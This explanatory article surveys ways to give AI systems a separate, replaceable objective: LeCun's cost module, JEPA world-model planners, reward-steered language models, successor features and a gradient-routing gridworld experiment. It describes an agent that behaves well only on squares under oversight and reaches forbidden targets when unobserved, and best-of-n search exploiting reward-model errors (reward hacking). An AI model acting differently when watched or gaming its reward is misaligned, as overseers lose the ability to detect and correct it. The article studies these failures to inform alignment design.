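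The cost module has two parts, an immutable intrinsic cost and a critic trained to predict its future values (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2024). To change the objective, designers would have to replace the intrinsic cost and retrain the critic, which would otherwise keep predicting the old cost. They could leave the world model unchanged.

Changing the cost might also require changes to two other modules. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the configurator sets up the cost for each task, so it helps determine the agent's aims. LeCun's 2022 slides describe a faster mode in which a policy module chooses an action without a search. If that policy had learned from plans made under the old cost, it would need retraining too.

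Researchers have since built systems with a learned world model, a planner and a much simpler cost. Many of them use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun also proposed. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a predictor learns how actions change this embedding. The user gives the system a picture of the desired result, and it plans as follows:

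1. The encoder converts the current image and the goal image into embeddings.
2. The planner samples many sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the embedding that each would lead to.
3. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's. It samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the search.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from step 1.

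*UniJEPA* (2026) defines the cost as the sum of ‖ẑₕ − z_g‖² over the steps of the plan, where ẑₕ is the predicted embedding after h steps and z_g is the embedding of the goal image. The goal image and this formula together specify the objective. Users can change the image without retraining anything, and engineers can also change the formula.

The best-known example is V-JEPA 2-AC. According to *RoboJEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC's developers trained its encoder on over a million hours of internet video and its predictor on a small amount of robot data, and it could then move objects with a robot arm without training on the specific task. RoboJEPA keeps such an encoder frozen and scales the predictor up to billions of parameters. Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC is slow, at about 16 seconds per action according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, but a comparable system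 that predicts whole images takes about 4 minutes.

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the user describe the goal in words, since a picture of the finished task is often hard to get in advance. A frozen video–language model converts the predicted future and the description into the same kind of embedding, and the future scores better the more similar the two are. In simulation, this system solved 87 per cent of 288 tasks with unfamiliar instructions and images, while ten models that turn images and instructions directly into actions averaged 22 per cent. In a second simulated test, the system completed all 70 trials, compared with 37 for one such model, but a modular planner that relied on a leading vision–language model also completed all 70. The separate objective may not be the main reason for the difference, since the systems also differ in other ways.

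### Steering a language model with a separate reward

A similar design works for text. A reference language model proposes answers, and a separate reward model scores them. The aim is to maximise the expected reward while staying close to the reference model, with β as the penalty for moving away from it. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) uses this objective, which has an exact solution:

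p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here p_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model assigns to answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer. Suppose the reference model usually gives a long answer, and the reward favours a short one.

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the reference model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0 | 2 |
| Probability after steering, β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
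| Probability after steering, β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

A developer changes the objective by swapping the reward model, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) does this with three reward models: one with 304 million parameters for helpful and harmless answers, one with 66 million for sentiment, and one with 7 billion for mathematical reasoning.

Nobody can calculate the formula over all possible answers, so practical methods approximate it. Best-of-n samples n complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward that any method could reach for a given distance from the reference model, and finds that best-of-n, despite its simplicity, comes close to this limit in its experiments. This result does not show whether the reward model itself is any good.

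Other methods steer the text token by token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of a score for the text so far. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) gets this score from a value function, which predicts the reward of the finished text. To save time, it scores only the few most likely tokens. Like LeCun's critic, the value function would need retraining if the reward changed.

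The reference model also contains part of the objective, because its probabilities reflect everything it has been trained to do. If the short answer had a probability of one in a million, a reward of 2 with β = 1 would raise it only to about seven in a million. With best-of-n, an answer the reference model gives once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 100 samples, whatever its reward.

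### Two experts and a gate

In the previous three designs, someone writes down an objective or trains a model of it. Cloud and colleagues tried to separate two learned behaviours without a reward that distinguished them. They used gradient routing, which masks gradients so that chosen data update only chosen parts of a network.

Their agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, both placed at random. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of them or after 32 steps. The developers want it to go to the diamond, but they can only sometimes see which of the two it reached. At the start of each episode, the diamond's square and the ghost's square are each independently under oversight with probability p. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the developers learn only that it reached one of the two. The agent can see which squares are under oversight,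 so it could learn to behave well only on those.

The network has two experts and a gate. For state s, it calculates

Γ(s)·E_diamond(s) + (1 − Γ(s))·E_ghost(s),

where the gate Γ(s) is between 0 and 1, and a final layer converts the result into probabilities for the four moves. Training rewards the agent equally for reaching either square. If the developers can see that it reached the diamond, only the diamond expert learns from the episode, and the gate learns to favour that expert. The same applies to the ghost. If they can't see what it reached, both experts and the gate learn as usual. After training, the developers set the gate to 1, so that only the diamond expert acts.

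Cloud and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. Data filtering trained an agent only on episodes whose outcome the developers knew, with a reward of +1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost. Below 40 per cent oversight, the agent never learned to reliably take the shortest path to the diamond. Naive training used all episodes and gave +1 for reaching anything except a ghost under oversight. This agent avoided ghosts under oversight but went to nearby ghosts without it.

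The diamond expert did better than both when oversight was low. It performed reasonably well with 1 per cent oversight, and with 5 per cent it matched the other methods' performance with six times as much. One per cent is still a lot of labels, because training ran for about 328 million steps, or at least 10 million episodes. Both the routing and the gate were necessary. With routing alone, the experts specialised early in training but on average lost this specialisation later. The gate alone did not reliably produce specialisation.

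The diamond expert had one persistent weakness. With 10 per cent oversight, its final return was about 0.2 lower than that of an agent trained on a random tenth of all episodes with every outcome visible. It almost never headed for the ghost, but it walked into the ghost if the ghost was on the shortest path to the diamond, because removing the part that seeks ghosts does not create an aim of avoiding them.

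Each expert contains both an aim and the skill of navigating towards it, so developers can use the gate to switch between the agent's two behaviours but would need a new expert for a third kind of target. Switching experts is therefore a much more limited way to replace an objective than changing w.

Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing that a behaviour requires, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether the system engages in it. An objective component would be close to a disposition. They expect dispositions to be easier to isolate than capabilities when two behaviours need the same skills, as hacking and cybersecurity research do. But after removing a disposition, developers couldn't freely retrain the system, because training might bring it back. Without retraining, the remaining parts may have to act in situations that the removed part used to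 handle. The experiment doesn't test these conjectures.

### When other parts keep the old objective

The junction example shows how an agent can receive a new objective and still act partly on the old one. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) reports an extreme case. An agent in a 10 by 10 grid had to reach a goal in one corner, and the goal moved to another corner every 400 episodes. The agent made 30 per cent of its moves at random throughout. It learned the first task but hit the limit of 200 steps on the others, then solved the first task easily when that goal returned. The old ψ may not be the only cause of these failures. The agent also failed to learn the new rewards, perhaps because it rarely reached the new goals.

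When Lehnert and colleagues made the agent's moves mostly random at the start of each task, it adapted well, averaging 34.5 steps per episode compared with 99.5 for an agent that learned Q directly. But the agent still had to adjust ψ to each new goal, so the old ψ was only a useful starting point.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that an agent with a stored policy can overlook a new reward even if it knows where the reward is. Planning again after each change avoids this problem. Value iteration does this by working out the best action at every state from the current rewards. The JEPA planners also avoid the problem, but they are slow, taking 16 seconds per action.

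An alternative that takes less computation is to store predictions that don't depend on the policy learned for the old objective. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses predictions based on a default policy and solves a small task on which ordinary successor features lead to the wrong choice. The solution hardly depends on which default policy the agent uses.

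Barreto and colleagues address this by storing several policies, each with its own ψ. The agent calculates each action's value under every stored policy and uses the highest. If the robot at the junction also had a policy for collecting litter, ψ for going left would be (0, 4) under that policy. With w = (0, 1), going left would be worth 4, and the robot would choose correctly. If the stored values are exact, the combined policy is never worse than any of the stored ones.

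They also prove that the combined policy's loss compared with the best possible one is at most

2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · d + ε),

where φ_max is the largest size of the features, d is the distance from the new w to the nearest w that the agent has trained on, and ε is the error in the stored values. Suppose γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, ε = 0 and every w has length 1. Total rewards then lie between −10 and 10. If d = 0.1, the loss is at most 2. If d = 1, the limit is 20, which covers the whole range and guarantees nothing. The agent can therefore be trusted with objectives similar to the old ones, but a developer correcting a seriously wrong objective may need a very different one.

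In practice the method can do better than this guarantee. In a navigation task whose rewards changed 250 times, it earned on average more than twice as much reward as another method that reused old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary learning. A simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 targets also improved on the other 8, but the designers had already prepared it for these new objectives by using the distances to all 12 targets as its features.

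More recent systems train a policy on a range of objectives. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary successor features evaluate existing policies quickly but don't directly provide the best policy for a new reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that, for each vector z, learn a policy trained to be the best for the reward φᵀz. Adapting to a new reward then only requires finding the right z by regression, though *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) points out that this still takes a set of states labelled with the new reward.

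Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, used this approach on a real humanoid robot. To find z, they take a sample of states from training, score each with the new reward, and average the states' learned descriptions B(s), weighted by these scores:

z = (1/N) · Σ r(sᵢ)B(sᵢ).

Without retraining, the robot followed rewards for walking at a given speed, raising its wrists and crouching. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. This is good evidence that a separate objective can redirect a physical robot while it stays competent, although the robot tests covered only selected tasks and did not measure performance numerically.

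In simulated tests, the version for the real robot scored 26 per cent lower on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information about the simulation, but only 2.5 per cent lower on copying movements. Li and colleagues suspect that estimating z from a small sample is part of the reason. Training included penalties for undesirable behaviour, such as pushing joints to their limits, and a reward for moving like a human. Changing z doesn't remove these, so part of the objective remains in the policy. Li and colleagues intended this, but an unwanted objective could remain in the same way.

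### When the cost's variables change their meaning

A cost module has to identify what it is rating, which in a learned system usually means reading learned variables. Suppose a cost penalises high values of one coordinate because that coordinate tracks how close a robot's arm is to a person. If the encoder keeps learning, the coordinate may come to track something else, and the cost would then penalise the wrong thing even though nobody had edited it. The same could happen to w if the features φ changed.

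The usual remedy is to freeze the encoder, as UniJEPA and RoboJEPA do. This keeps the variables fixed but also prevents the encoder from learning new concepts. Goal images also reduce the problem, because the same encoder processes the current image and the goal. If further training only rotated the embeddings, the distance between the current image's embedding and the goal's would not change.

Even with a frozen encoder, distance can be a poor measure of success. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses an encoder that divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 1,280 numbers. The simple cost averages the squared differences over all these numbers, so a cup that covers three patches directly accounts for only about 1 per cent of the terms. A plan that puts the cup in the wrong place but leaves the robot's arm exactly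 as in the goal image could therefore score better than one that puts the cup in the right place. To address this, the paper learns a new cost while keeping the encoder and the world model fixed.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an object's position can be easy to read from an embedding and still hardly affect the distances between embeddings. Its method, SCALE, trains the embeddings so that these distances correlate with differences in task-relevant properties, such as an object's position and orientation. SCALE improved planning success on both manipulation and navigation tasks. But someone has to choose the properties, so an objective that depends on other properties might still have little influence on the cost.

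### When the planner exploits errors in the cost

A planner looks for the plan with the best score, so it tends to find plans that score higher than they should. Suppose ordinary answers get a score of 3 from a reward model, but one answer in 1,000 is a bad one that mistakenly gets a 10. Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest score, so with 10 samples it has about a 1 per cent chance of picking a bad one. With 1,000 samples the chance is 63 per cent, so a more thorough search makes the result worse even though the reward model hasn't changed.

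*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) describes this weakness of best-of-n, known as reward hacking, and offers soft best-of-n as a remedy. Soft best-of-n chooses a sample with probability proportional to exp(r/β) instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If one of 1,000 samples is the bad answer, it has a 52 per cent chance of being chosen with β = 1 and a 3 per cent chance with β = 2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* also finds more reward hacking when the penalty for diverging from the reference model is smaller.

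But the same caution also preserves the reference model's old behavior. With β = 2, an excellent answer with a score of 10 would be just as unlikely as the bad one. Developers should stay close to the reference model if they distrust the new reward and move away from it if they distrust the reference model, so no value of β addresses both concerns.

A second score can help if it makes different errors from the first. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* combines the reward with a separate safety cost and sets the balance between them to satisfy a safety constraint, without manual tuning. The planner could still exploit answers that both scores get wrong.

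The naive agent in the gridworld exploited a gap in its reward, because it was rewarded for reaching ghosts that nobody could identify. Gradient routing avoided this without a better reward by using the same labels to decide which expert should learn. Cloud and colleagues suggest that controlling which part of a system learns could avoid the exploitation that penalising bad behaviour often causes. Their evidence comes from one very simple environment, and the method also requires the part that is kept to behave sensibly by itself.

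### A replaceable objective can still be wrong

Even if all these remedies worked, someone would still have to choose the objective. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* raises this objection to LeCun's design, which he presents as a path to AI that is controllable and even kind. The essay accepts that this is possible, but only if researchers solve a hard technical problem that centres on the intrinsic cost. Because the cost has its own module, researchers know where the solution has to go, but they still have to find it.

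Suppose engineers replace a delivery robot's objective with the number of parcels delivered minus the energy used. Even if the replacement works perfectly, the robot might take a short cut through a playground, because the formula doesn't mention children. Keeping the objective in a separate component makes such a mistake easier to correct, but only after someone has noticed it. The naive gridworld agent, for example, avoided ghosts whenever its developers could see which square it had reached, so they would have had no reason to replace its reward.
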